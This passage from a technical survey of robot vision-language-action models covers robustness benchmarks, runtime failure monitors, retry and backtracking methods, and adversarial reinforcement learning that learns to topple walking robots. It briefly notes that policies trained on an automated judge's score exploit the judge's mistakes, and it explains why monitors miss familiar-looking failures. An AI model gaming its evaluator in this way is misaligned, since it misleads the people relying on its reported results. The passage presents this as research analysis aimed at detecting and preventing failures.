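| UniVLA | 95.2% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.6% | 69.0% | 42.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 85.0% | 53.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 65.1% | 21.6% | 61.0% | 73.2% | 61.6% |

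Every model did worst when the camera moved or the arm started in a different pose. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable for the camera, since some variants doubled its distance or moved it far around the scene. Such camera changes may never happen in a factory that bolts its camera down, but different starting poses are harder to avoid when nobody resets the arm between jobs.

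A wrist camera helps a lot when the room camera is moved or blocked. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera succeeded in only 10.4% of the variants with a moved room camera. When the researchers blacked out the room camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view of a grasp stays much the same wherever the room camera stands.

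Training on varied scenes helped much more with one of the two big weaknesses than with the other. After further training on more than 20,000 successful recordings from altered scenes, the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained three VLAs on distorted images and instructions. Success rates rose by 13 to 16 percentage points on the kinds of distortion used in training and by 6 to 14 points on kinds not used in training.

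Newer systems do far better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 87.8% across the seven factors, against 85.7% for π0.5. With a changed starting pose, it reports 96.2%, while no model in the table reached 50%. Large changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain a problem for it. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another recent model on all 10,030 variants without extra training, and the model succeeded in 80.0% of them. That is a big improvement on 2025, but the same model scored 96.75% on the original tasks, so the changes still made it fail about six times as often.

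Real changes also tend to occur together. A robot that moves to a new kitchen gets new lighting, objects and a new viewpoint all at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, such as a moved camera and a noisy image, and the success rate was lower than multiplying the separate effects would predict.

### Blocked views and late commands

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes the scene and what the cameras see. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes faulty position readings and slow communication, problems that robots also face. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance to 40 LIBERO tasks, at three strengths and with five random seeds, for 13,200 disturbed attempts per model. Seven models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed attempts but in 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. π0.5 had the highest success rate in both cases.

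The next table shows how much of its normal success rate the average model kept under five of the worst disturbances.

| Disturbance | Share of normal success kept | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 32.7% | 22.8–44.2% |
| Errors in the measured gripper pose | 39.1% | 29.3–50.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3–68.6% |
| Commands carried out late | 47.7% | 42.3–58.8% |
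| Irrelevant clauses added to the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4–71.7% |

Covering 10% to 40% of the image with a shape did the most damage. Late commands hurt every model, and with a delay of five steps, the models kept between 15.7% and 44.5% of their normal success. Randomly dropping up to a fifth of the commands did less harm than delay in all seven models, presumably because the command after a dropped one still arrives on time, while a constant delay makes every correction late.

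Some near-total failures don't show up in the averages. π0.5 was the best model overall, but under the strongest motion blur it kept only 0.5% of its normal success. For someone choosing a VLA for a fast-moving arm, that result would matter much more than the ranking.

However, some other difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs may have lowered all the disturbed scores. The average model lost over a fifth of its successes even under the least harmful of the 22 disturbances, extra objects on the table. One model kept about 68% of its successes at all three strengths of blur, although stronger blur should do more harm. Running the disturbance code with its strength set to zero would test for such a difference. Until someone does this, the comparisons between disturbances seem more trustworthy than the size of the overall drop.

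### Memorised scenes and ignored instructions

A model could score well on familiar tasks by finding the named object and picking it up, or by recognising the scene and repeating the motion it learned for that scene in training. To distinguish between these strategies, Zhou and colleagues changed the scene or the instruction so that the memorised motion would be wrong.

One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the bottle was removed, the gripper still closed where the bottle normally stood. When a can of alphabet soup was put there instead, the robot picked up the soup. When the instruction was replaced by "xxx", the robot made nearly the same motion and picked up the dressing. When the target object was moved, the gripper went to the old position. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the object was moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 never did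 beyond about 0.4.

*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects LIBERO-PRO results for π0.5. The model's success rate averages about 21% when objects swap places and about 1% when the instruction is for a different task.

This is unsurprising given the training data. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a network can copy the demonstrations perfectly while ignoring the instruction, and the training error doesn't penalize this. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one on one set of LIBERO tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the model usually still reached for the original one.

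A stable score under changed instructions can therefore be a bad sign. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), Morgan, Oh and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller network that gets no pretraining on web data. They trained both on 100 demonstrations of each of 28 simulated tasks and tested them under 19 kinds of change, with 200 attempts per task and change. Every change to the language, including rewording and random English words, lowered ACT's success by less than 1%. The researchers suspect that ACT ignores its instructions.

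π0.5 did react to the words. On two-armed tasks, its success fell by 64% with a reworded instruction, 72% with none, 88% with an instruction from another task and 91% with random words. Only the first of these is clearly a fault. A robot that obeyed the instruction from another task would fail the original task too, so the 88% can't tell us whether π0.5 was following the new instruction or was merely confused by it. The reworded instruction meant the same as the original and should have made no difference. (π0.5 was also weak on these tasks to begin with, at 12.6% on average, and the researchers left out tasks with a success rate below 10% when averaging the effects.)

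Instructions evidently do affect the motions of models like OpenVLA-OFT, but not reliably through their meaning. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues kept the original instruction and added one irrelevant clause. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell almost to zero, which couldn't have happened if the network ignored the text. The format of the added clause may also have mattered, since OpenVLA-OFT performed much better with the longer, more conversational instructions in LIBERO-Plus.

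Different training can make a model's actions depend on the instruction. Yang and colleagues trained Leap-VLA on instructions that didn't fit the scene, and it learned to stop instead of moving the wrong object. In results collected by Bao and colleagues, a version of π0.5 trained further with reinforcement learning averaged about 52% on LIBERO-PRO's changed instructions. The best systems in those results use a language model to read the instruction and choose the target, so the VLA only has to grasp it. With GPT-6 Astra as the language model, such a system succeeded in 92.6% of all attempts, and in 96.5% when it could also look up parts of a demonstration video.

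### Ten stages at 95%

Many useful jobs are chains of smaller ones. If a job has ten stages and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Retries could greatly improve reliability. If the robot could detect each failure and retry the stage once, with the same independent chance of success, each stage would succeed 99.75% of the time and the whole job about 98% of the time.

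But a policy without memory may repeat its mistake. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) proves this for a simple task with $N$ stages. Each stage has two possible approaches, only one of which works, and the more likely one is right with probability $\rho$. If a failed attempt leaves the scene looking the same, a deterministic policy will choose the same approach on every retry. Its chance of finishing the task is at most $\rho^N$, which is under 3% for $\rho = 0.7$ and ten stages. A policy that generates its actions from random noise might vary its approach by chance, but nothing makes it avoid the one that just failed.

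Stages also affect each other. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested a VLA that succeeded in 80% of attempts at single skills in a simulated kitchen. They combined it with a language model that chose the next sub-task and gave the pair 20 longer jobs, each with 2 to 15 sub-tasks and some driving between work areas. The pair completed 19 of 100 attempts. If the sub-tasks were independent and each succeeded 80% of the time, a job with two would succeed 64% of the time and a job with fifteen about 3.5%, so the number of sub-tasks alone could account for much of the drop.

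For each of the 81 failures, they looked for the earliest error that the robot never corrected. An AI coding agent suggested causes from the recordings, and human reviewers checked them. In a sample of 30 failures, three reviewers all agreed on 26. Planning errors caused 21% of the failures, for example when the language model chose the wrong target or lost track of what the robot had already done. Driving and parking errors caused another 26%, often because the robot reached the right counter but stopped where its arm couldn't do the job properly. The remaining 53% were handling errors, such as a grasp slightly off the object.

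The team then added a remedy for each cause without retraining the VLA. They gave the language model a summary of a demonstration video and a searchable memory of earlier images. They also used depth measurements to let the robot check whether it had parked within reach and adjust its gripper before contact. Together these changes raised success from 19% to 47%, and better parking produced the largest single gain, from 29% to 40%. On new scenes, success rose from 18% to 49%. On a physical robot, it rose from 5 to 13 of 20 trials, a difference that chance would produce about 2.5% of the time. Xiaomi Robotics 1, a recent VLA, reached 44% on the same jobs without any of these additions, so better parking can't be the only way to raise success.

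*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) gives a small-scale example of the hand-over problem, in which a humanoid had to walk through a door and then go to an object. Multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks gives 89%, but the robot completed both in sequence only 71% of the time. The direction it faced after the door varied slightly, and sometimes the object was no longer in view. This problem did not appear when each skill was tested alone, because those tests began from a sensible starting position.

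### Do simulated failures carry over?

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, which might exaggerate the faults of real VLAs or miss them. Morgan and colleagues checked this for Colosseum V2 by training ACT on five tasks with a physical arm and testing it under seven conditions, with 20 trials per combination. Simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones ($R^2 = 0.49$) and were usually higher. On their fitted line, a real success rate of 30% corresponds to about 41% in simulation.

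The effects of the changes carried over better from simulation to hardware. When the researchers expressed each result as a share of the success rate under normal conditions, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. Simulation can therefore identify a change that halves a robot's success rate, but it can't reliably rank two changes with similar effects. The researchers didn't test π0.5 on the physical arm, so they observed its trouble with reworded instructions only in simulation.

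*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, ranked three systems in the same order in simulation and on two kinds of real robot arm. Only six rankings are possible, so this agreement is weak evidence by itself. More usefully, as tasks grew from one step to five, success on hardware also fell much faster for the plain learned policy than for systems with a planner.

The benchmarks probably exaggerate the models' fragility in one respect. Many of the models had their final training on LIBERO's own demonstrations, which have a fixed camera and little variety, so memorising the scene worked well. A VLA trained in hundreds of different homes has less opportunity to memorise, and its LIBERO results after such narrow training may be a poor guide to how it would behave with its original training.

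In other respects the simulators are too easy. Colosseum V2 contains only rigid objects, and Morgan and colleagues list cloth and other soft materials, uncertain friction and force feedback among its omissions. A VLA could therefore succeed under all 19 of its changes and still fail at a task such as folding a damp towel.

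## Detecting, explaining and recovering from a failure during a run

A robot that retried each failed stage would finish many more long jobs, but it first has to detect the failure. Roboticists use a runtime monitor, a separate check that raises an alarm when a running policy is failing. They have to choose which signal to monitor and how large it must get to trigger the alarm. The robot also needs a response to the alarm that prevents more failures than it causes.

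### Signals

Most policies replace each action chunk before the robot has finished it, so the end of the old chunk covers the same moments as the start of the new one. The two predictions mostly agree when a run is going well, but in a failing run the planned path may pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used this in a monitor called Sentinel, which later became a chapter of Agia's dissertation. Comparing two single chunks would be misleading, because these policies generate actions from random noise and both ways round the obstacle may be fine. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of chunks at each query and measures the statistical distance $D_i$ between the new batch and the previous one, over the moments they share. It adds these distances up as the run proceeds:

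$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} D_i$$

The sum grows quickly after one large reversal, but also when an arm jitters slightly all the way through.

Some policies act consistently even as they fail, for example when the arm stalls or steadily carries an object to the wrong place. For these failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model a video of the run, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is still making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled arm but too slow for a fall like that of Bora's humanoid, which toppled in about two seconds. The model also needs the video. When GPT-4o received only the latest image, it flagged every run, including the successful ones.

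In simulated tests where most failures were of the consistent kind, the plan comparison caught 44% of them. The two checks together caught 93% but raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a physical robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successes. With only 10 failures in the test, the true detection rate could be as low as 69%.

Neither of Sentinel's checks needs recorded failures, which helps with a new robot that hasn't failed much yet. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, includes two other monitors that don't need them. FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs and scores how far the current run departs from them. FIPER combines measures of how unfamiliar the policy's observations are and how uncertain its action chunks are.

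An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure, however. In one of the Sentinel tests, two simulated robots had to close a box of a size not seen in the demonstrations, and they succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared the observations with those from earlier successful runs flagged all of these successes as failures, while the plan comparison flagged 7% of them.

If recorded failures are available, a monitor can learn from them. SAFE trains a small network on a VLA's internal activations, using runs labelled as successes or failures. According to Wan and colleagues, successful and failed runs form separable patterns inside the VLA, and some of these patterns carry over to new tasks. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) reports an AUROC of 72–93% for SAFE on LIBERO. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would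 give 50%.

All these signals except the video check describe the policy rather than the task. Wan and colleagues warn that a failure can pass as reliable behaviour if it is familiar to the policy. A monitor that used policy signals alone would probably not have flagged the VLAs that reached for the salad dressing's usual place regardless of what was there.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to set the alarm threshold from successful runs. Take $M$ successful runs, sort their final scores from low to high, and set the threshold to the $k$-th score, where

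$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate that the operator will tolerate. A new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that its score exceeds the threshold is therefore at most $1 - k/(M+1)$, which is never more than $\delta$. Sentinel's score only grows during a run, so a run that ends below the threshold can't have raised an alarm on the way.

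With 50 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold is the second-highest score, and a successful run raises a false alarm at most 2/51 of the time, or 3.9%. This bound doesn't depend on what the score measures, so the method is easy to apply to almost any monitor. FAIL-Detect and SAFE use a version with a threshold that changes during the run.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee about detection would also require recorded failures.

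The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of successful runs that a team might have recorded. With 50 runs, there is about a 28% chance that a team's threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 5%. The chair test used ten runs, and no threshold taken from ten scores can guarantee a rate below 1/11, or about 9%. A 5% guarantee takes at least 19 runs.

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that a new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the boxes are larger or the light is dimmer, even successful runs may all score higher than the recorded ones. The detectors that compared observations had thresholds set for about 5% false alarms, but their false-alarm rate with the new boxes was 100%. SAFE's guarantee can fail in the same way when the robot moves to tasks that weren't in the calibration set.

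Retraining the policy, for instance on failures the monitor collected, also changes the scores, so the team has to recalibrate. Wan and colleagues mention methods that recalibrate continuously, but these methods' guarantees hold only in the long run. Even a successful intervention creates a problem, because the threshold was set using uninterrupted runs, and a run in which the robot has backed up and tried again no longer resembles them.

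So the guarantee is strongest in familiar conditions, where the policy is least likely to need a monitor. The plan comparison still worked with the new boxes, but that is an experimental result from one task, which the theorem does not guarantee.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 2% of them fail. The monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs:

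| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 18 |
| Successes | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are real. At 20 attempts an hour, the robot fails 0.4 times an hour, but the monitor raises 1.3 alarms an hour. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 1.8%.

Monitors usually look much better on test sets because test sets contain many failures. If half of the 1,000 runs failed, the same monitor would raise 475 alarms, and 95% of them would be for real failures. Sentinel's chair test was split evenly between failures and successes.

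Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested a failure detector for π0.5 on 2,772 simulated runs, of which 135 failed. At a strict threshold, the detector flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes, so about two thirds of its alarms were correct. At a looser threshold, it flagged 96% of failures and 6.1% of successes, so fewer than half of its alarms were correct.

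Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot pauses for a second, 49 false alarms in 1,000 runs are only a nuisance. If a technician has to cross the factory each time, people will soon start to ignore the alarms. For a robot carrying hot oil, a monitor might be worth having even if nine in ten of its alarms are false.

### Automatic judges of success

A robot that retries must also detect when the task is done. In a simulator, a short program can check the exact final position of each object. On hardware, a vision-language model is increasingly used to assess success from video, and such models make mistakes that people don't. Wan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading models classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

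Retrying makes a robot more likely to report a failed task as finished. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes but also 10% of failures, and the robot repeats the task until the judge accepts an attempt. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, about 97% of accepted attempts are real successes. With the same judge but a 10% chance of success per attempt, only half are.

For this reason, a single accuracy figure isn't very informative. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, along with the number and source of the runs. One judge in their survey was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a learned simulator than on real recordings of the same tasks. The people who supply the reference labels also make errors, and papers seldom report how many.

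The final state can also be right even when the run was unacceptable. An arm might put the plate in the rack after knocking a glass off the counter, and a check of only the plate's position would count the run as a success. On benchmarks that score safety separately, Wan and colleagues found that policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

How accurate a judge must be depends on its use. When a team ranks finished policies, a few random mistakes tend to average out. But a policy trained on the judge's score will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as in the wrong-drawer experiment. Wan and colleagues say runtime monitors also need high accuracy, because one wrongly approved action can damage the robot.

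### Explaining the failure

An alarm signals that something is wrong but not what the robot should change. Several systems therefore have a language model explain the failure, then use the explanation to make a new plan.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) introduced the basic method, which turns the robot's camera images, depth measurements and sound into text, such as "pot is inside robot gripper" or "something drops". GPT-4 then checks whether each stage of the plan reached its goal. At the first stage that didn't, it uses the earlier events to explain the failure. If every stage succeeded and the task still failed, the plan must have been wrong, for instance because it had the robot put the pot on one burner and light another. A planner then uses the explanation to write a new sequence of actions from the present state.

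Liu and colleagues tested replanning with and without an explanation of the failure, using 100 simulated failures that they had caused on purpose. With an explanation, the new plan completed the task after 79.1% of execution failures and 80.7% of planning failures, compared with 41.9% and 56.1% without one. In one failure, a cup was already inside the coffee machine. With an explanation, the planner moved the cup away first, but without one it repeated the original plan.

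This is good evidence that the extra text helps, but it doesn't show that the text has to be a correct explanation. An explanation also includes facts about earlier events, such as when the pot fell, which the planner without an explanation didn't receive. Liu and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the method. The table gives the results for execution failures.

| Version | Explanations judged correct | Failures corrected |
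|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.4% | 79.1% |
| Observations from the end of each stage only | 76.7% | 51.2% |
| Summary written by a language model | 55.8% | 65.1% |
| No stage-by-stage check | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| No explanation | – | 41.9% |

The second row doesn't beat the third and fourth, which suggests that correct explanations weren't what mattered. However, the percentages are based on 43 failures, so these smaller gaps could be chance. The simulator also supplied exact information about the objects. On 30 failures recorded with a physical arm, the explanations were correct somewhat less often, and the researchers didn't test whether they led to successful corrections.

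Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2025) trained *AHA*, a vision-language model, specifically to explain robot failures. They altered successful simulated demonstrations to make them fail in seven ways, such as leaving the gripper open, rotating it wrongly or swapping the target object, which produced 49,000 examples with known causes. They then used AHA inside three existing systems and reported an average success rate 21.4% higher than with GPT-4 models.

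That average covers three quite different gains, all in simulation. When AHA explained failed policies to a language model that was rewriting the reward, as in Eureka, the success rate was 22.3 percentage points higher than with GPT-4o's explanations. In a planning system, the gain was 36.7 points, or 11 more successes in 30 trials. When AHA only checked whether each sub-task had succeeded, the gain was 5 points. All three results compare AHA with another model's feedback rather than with no feedback. They suggest that better feedback leads to better results, but in the planning system AHA also decided whether a plan met the goal, so its explanations may not account for the whole gain. On the physical-arm failures from REFLECT, AHA judged success or failure correctly 64% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o.

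Both systems correct the plan, which doesn't help much if the plan was right and the gripper was two centimetres off. *Phoenix* (Xia, Feng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the robot's motions instead. Five times a second, a vision-language model chooses one of 37 coarse motions, such as "move arm right with gripper closed". A second model checks the choice, and if it detects a failure, it states the problem and a goal before picking a better motion. A smaller policy turns the motion into 20 actions a second.

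On nine simulated tasks, success averaged 46.9% without the second model and 57.8% with it. Some of that gain came from extra training data, since training the first model alone with the correction data added raised success to 49.6%. When people corrected the motions instead, success was 78.9%, though with only ten trials per task. On a physical arm opening a drawer, Phoenix succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without corrections.

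The human result shows that accurate corrections help. The main experiments in *REFLECT*, *AHA* and *Phoenix* don't settle whether the robot also benefits from the explanation that precedes a correction. A direct test would give the planner the same facts each time, with the right explanation, a plausible wrong one or none. If the wrong explanation helped as much as the right one, the benefit would come from the facts or the extra attempt.

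### Stopping and asking

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. An arm above a table can usually stop safely, but a humanoid in mid-stride can't. Some motion planners prepare for this by allowing only motions that end in a full stop. In one method that Wan and colleagues describe, the planner checks each candidate motion, including its final braking, against the obstacles. If no new motion passes, the robot completes the last one that did and comes to rest. Like other classical guarantees, this method's guarantee depends on the model of the robot.

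The robot can also ask a person for help. KnowNo, another method in the survey, uses conformal prediction to list the plausible actions and asks for help if there is more than one. This works well for ambiguous instructions, such as "take the bowl" when two bowls are on the table. For physical failures, asking for help takes up a technician's time, and how much depends on the rate of false alarms.

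### Going back and trying again

If nobody is available to help, the robot can retry by itself. A policy without memory may repeat its mistake, so something about the situation has to change before it tries again.

In Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, a small network estimates the probability that an attempt will fail, using features that the VLA has already computed. The network adds less than 1% to the VLA's size and learns only from recorded attempts labelled as successes or failures. When the estimate passes a threshold, the controller pauses the VLA, moves the arm back along its recent path, and then lets the VLA take over again. The method never changes the VLA's weights.

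The controller reverses the motion the arm actually made, not the motion the VLA commanded. If the arm pushed against a table and didn't move, reversing the command would undo a movement that never happened. The controller also reverses the gripper commands, so an arm that retreats past the point where it grasped an object lets go of the object.

The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, with 2,500 attempts per entry. Runs with and without backtracking all had twice the usual time limit, so extra time doesn't explain the gains.

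| Policy | VLA alone | With Backtrack | Failures removed | Failures removed, all four LIBERO sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% | 20% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% | 26% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% | 20% |

The researchers chose the settings on three of the five random seeds. On the other two, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST persisted, while the gain for π0.5 fell from 1.6 points to 0.7.

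Nearly all failures triggered the detector. For SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, the controller stepped in during 42.6% of attempts, or 1,065. By subtraction, roughly 110 of these would have succeeded without backtracking. With backtracking and retries, about 300 succeeded and the other 765 or so failed.

A simple formula shows when such a method is worth using. Let $S$ and $F$ be the shares of attempts that succeed and fail without help. If the intervention rescues a fraction $c$ of the failures and spoils a fraction $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

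$$cF - bS$$

For SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, $S$ is only 1.6 times $F$, so the method can make some mistakes and still raise the success rate. On LIBERO's object tasks, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time, which makes $S$ 124 times $F$. Turning 1% of those successes into failures would lower the success rate even if the method rescued every failure. Consistent with this, Backtrack made little difference on most of the shorter tasks, and for π0-FAST it slightly lowered the observed success rate on two of the three shorter sets.

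The settings also matter. With a looser threshold, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long fell by 1.9 points when retreats varied in length, but rose by 0.8 points when they were short and fixed. Landeg and Tambe suggest that long retreats after frequent alarms use up the time limit.

It isn't clear why the second try works. The arm returns only approximately to its old position, the objects may have moved, and the VLA samples new actions. The experiments don't separate these possible causes, and they were all run in simulation.

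### Calling in a stronger policy

Chen's method, AEGIS, runs the small policy SmolVLA by default. When a detector predicts failure from SmolVLA's internal activations, AEGIS switches to π0.5, a better policy about nine times as large, for at least 30 steps.

Using a stronger policy might help no matter when it happens, so Chen added two controls. One gave π0.5 about the same amount of time at moments chosen without the detector, and the other switched at random. All versions ran from the same 700 starting situations in simulation. SmolVLA on its own failed in 646 of them.

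| When π0.5 takes over | Failures rescued (of 646) | Successes spoiled (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| On the detector's alarm | 65 | 10 |
| Same amount of time, chosen blindly | 30 | 17 |
| At random | 33 | 10 |

The detector roughly doubled the number of rescues, so its timing seems to matter. The simulator didn't give identical results on different computers. When Chen recalculated using repeated runs, the detector's advantage over blind switching shrank from 5.4 points to a median of 2.5 but never reversed.

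AEGIS rescued 10.1% of the failures, fewer than two other responses. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and retrying with SmolVLA rescued 15.5%, and running π0.5 from start to finish rescued 31.9%. AEGIS used π0.5 on only 38% of steps, so the main argument for it is that it saves computation.

The low baseline is a bigger problem. SmolVLA succeeded in 7.7% of attempts in this experiment and π0.5 in 36.0%, whereas Landeg and Tambe measured 84.6% and 98.2% on the same set of tasks, and Chen's own pilot study found about 33% and 95%. Something in the main experiment seems to have handicapped both policies. The three rows of the table still make a fair comparison, but the size of the benefit may not carry over to a policy that works.

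The formula above suggests that the gain could even become a loss. AEGIS spoiled 10 of 54 successes, or 18.5%. If the same rates applied to a policy that succeeds 84.6% of the time, the method would add 1.6 points to the success rate by rescuing failed runs and subtract 15.7 by spoiling successful ones. AEGIS might well spoil fewer runs with a better baseline, and 54 successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. But even a rate of 9%, near the bottom of the 95% interval, would subtract far more than the rescues add.

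### Failures that can't be undone

Backtracking can return an arm to an earlier position, but it doesn't undo effects such as spilled milk. Landeg and Tambe state that their method doesn't restore objects that have moved and can't help once the task has become physically impossible. Backtracking may even do more damage, for example if the arm drags its sleeve of cables through whatever it has just knocked over. A stronger policy may pick up a fallen cup, but it still can't reverse permanent damage such as a broken cup.

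When a failure would break something, the alarm has to come before it happens. Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Backtrack's detector usually raises the alarm early, on average between 11% and 22% of the way through the time limit. This is encouraging, but the detector learned from labels for whole attempts, which treat a dropped egg and a missed grasp alike, so its alarm indicates that the task will fail, not that something is about to break.

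Some safety filters are designed specifically to prevent irreversible failures. In one that Wan and colleagues describe, a classifier learns which images show a failure, and a learned model predicts how each action would change the scene. The filter then computes which states make failure unavoidable, and overrides the policy before the robot reaches one. This depends on accurate predictions, and the model's predictions are least reliable in situations it hasn't seen. Later versions treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, which makes the robot more cautious but brings back the false alarms.

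## Searching for failures in simulation and training on them

A runtime monitor can raise an alarm only after a run has begun to go wrong. Developers can also search for failures beforehand in a simulator, where a fall damages no hardware, and then train the policy on the failures they find.

### Why random tests miss rare failures

The simplest search is to run the policy many times under random conditions and count the failures. If the policy fails with probability $p$, the failure rate measured in $N$ runs has a relative standard error of

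$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

so rare failures take a very large number of runs to measure, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, report that a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, failed about once in 2,800 runs on random terrain. Measuring that rate to within 10% would take about 280,000 runs. The better the policy gets, the fewer failures each batch of runs contains to learn from.

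Some failures also require a particular sequence of events. Suppose a robot falls only if ten pushes in a row each come from a specific quarter of the compass. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a million tries, so 1,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it. A second learner has a much better chance because it can choose each push based on how the robot responded to the last one.

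Early searches for disturbances didn't use this advantage. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) looked for harmful ways to strengthen or weaken the joints of two simulated walkers, but each change stayed constant for the whole run. An evolutionary search did better than random search on the four-legged walker, but neither search found anything that did much harm to the humanoid.

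### An adversary that learns to topple the robot

The founding study for walking robots came from ETH Zurich in 2024. Shi and colleagues used deep RL to train a second policy, the adversary, against a finished walking controller for ANYmal. The adversary observes the same things as the controller and chooses a disturbance at every control step. Its reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + c_1 g_z + c_2(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_3\sum_j \max\Big(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}}-1\Big)$$

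The first term subtracts one point from the adversary's reward for every step on which the robot hasn't failed. The other terms give the adversary partial credit for tilting the robot's body ($g_z$), shaking it (with roll and pitch speeds $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$) and driving the joint torques $\tau_j$ past their limits.

Shi and colleagues tried rewarding the adversary with the negative of the walker's reward, but the robot stayed up. A fall gives the walker a reward of zero, while walking badly brings penalties, so the adversary scored higher by making the robot walk badly than by knocking it over.

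The team capped the size of the adversary's disturbances and how fast they could change, because a big enough push can topple any robot, so failures found without limits would prove nothing. They also penalised large weights in the adversary's network, because without that penalty the adversary switched between the two extremes faster than real sensor errors do.

They first attacked a simple controller that walked forward on flat ground without seeing the terrain. The adversary could push the body, which weighs about 50 kg, with up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard push tests of the same strength, including constant pushes, changing pushes and short impacts, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The trained adversary toppled the robot every time, but it had practised in simulation first, so it and the push tests didn't use the same number of runs. The team also gave 100 volunteers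 with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. The quickest of the three took 4 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary restricted to five decisions a second and fewer observations.

The stronger controller was the kind that team CERBERUS used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. Here the adversary could alter the speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s, add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. No single disturbance toppled the simulated robot, but every combination of two did. On stairs, one adversary turned the robot towards the edge and then made it fall.

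Nobody can apply exact forces to the feet of a real robot, so the hardware test used only false commands and orientation errors. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on a flat floor both in simulation and in reality. In the real test, a safety stop ended the run before the robot hit the ground. With errors scaled down to 2° or less, the robot stayed up in both.

Errors of 3° are realistic in size, since motion capture on a flat indoor floor showed that the robot's ordinary estimate was off by almost that much at worst. Their timing is much less realistic, because real errors don't depend on what would tip the robot over next. The experiment therefore shows that small errors can cause a fall, but not how often they will. The same method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 running a published MPC controller, so the vulnerability isn't limited to neural networks.

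### Attack, retrain and attack again

To repair the controller, the team resumed its training and replaced some of the random disturbances with the adversary's. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained controller.

In the simple case, the first adversary could push the robot to only one side. After the controller learned to cope with those pushes, a new adversary that could push to either side toppled it again, mostly by pushing it to the other side. The setup made this outcome almost certain, because the controller had been retrained only on pushes to one side.

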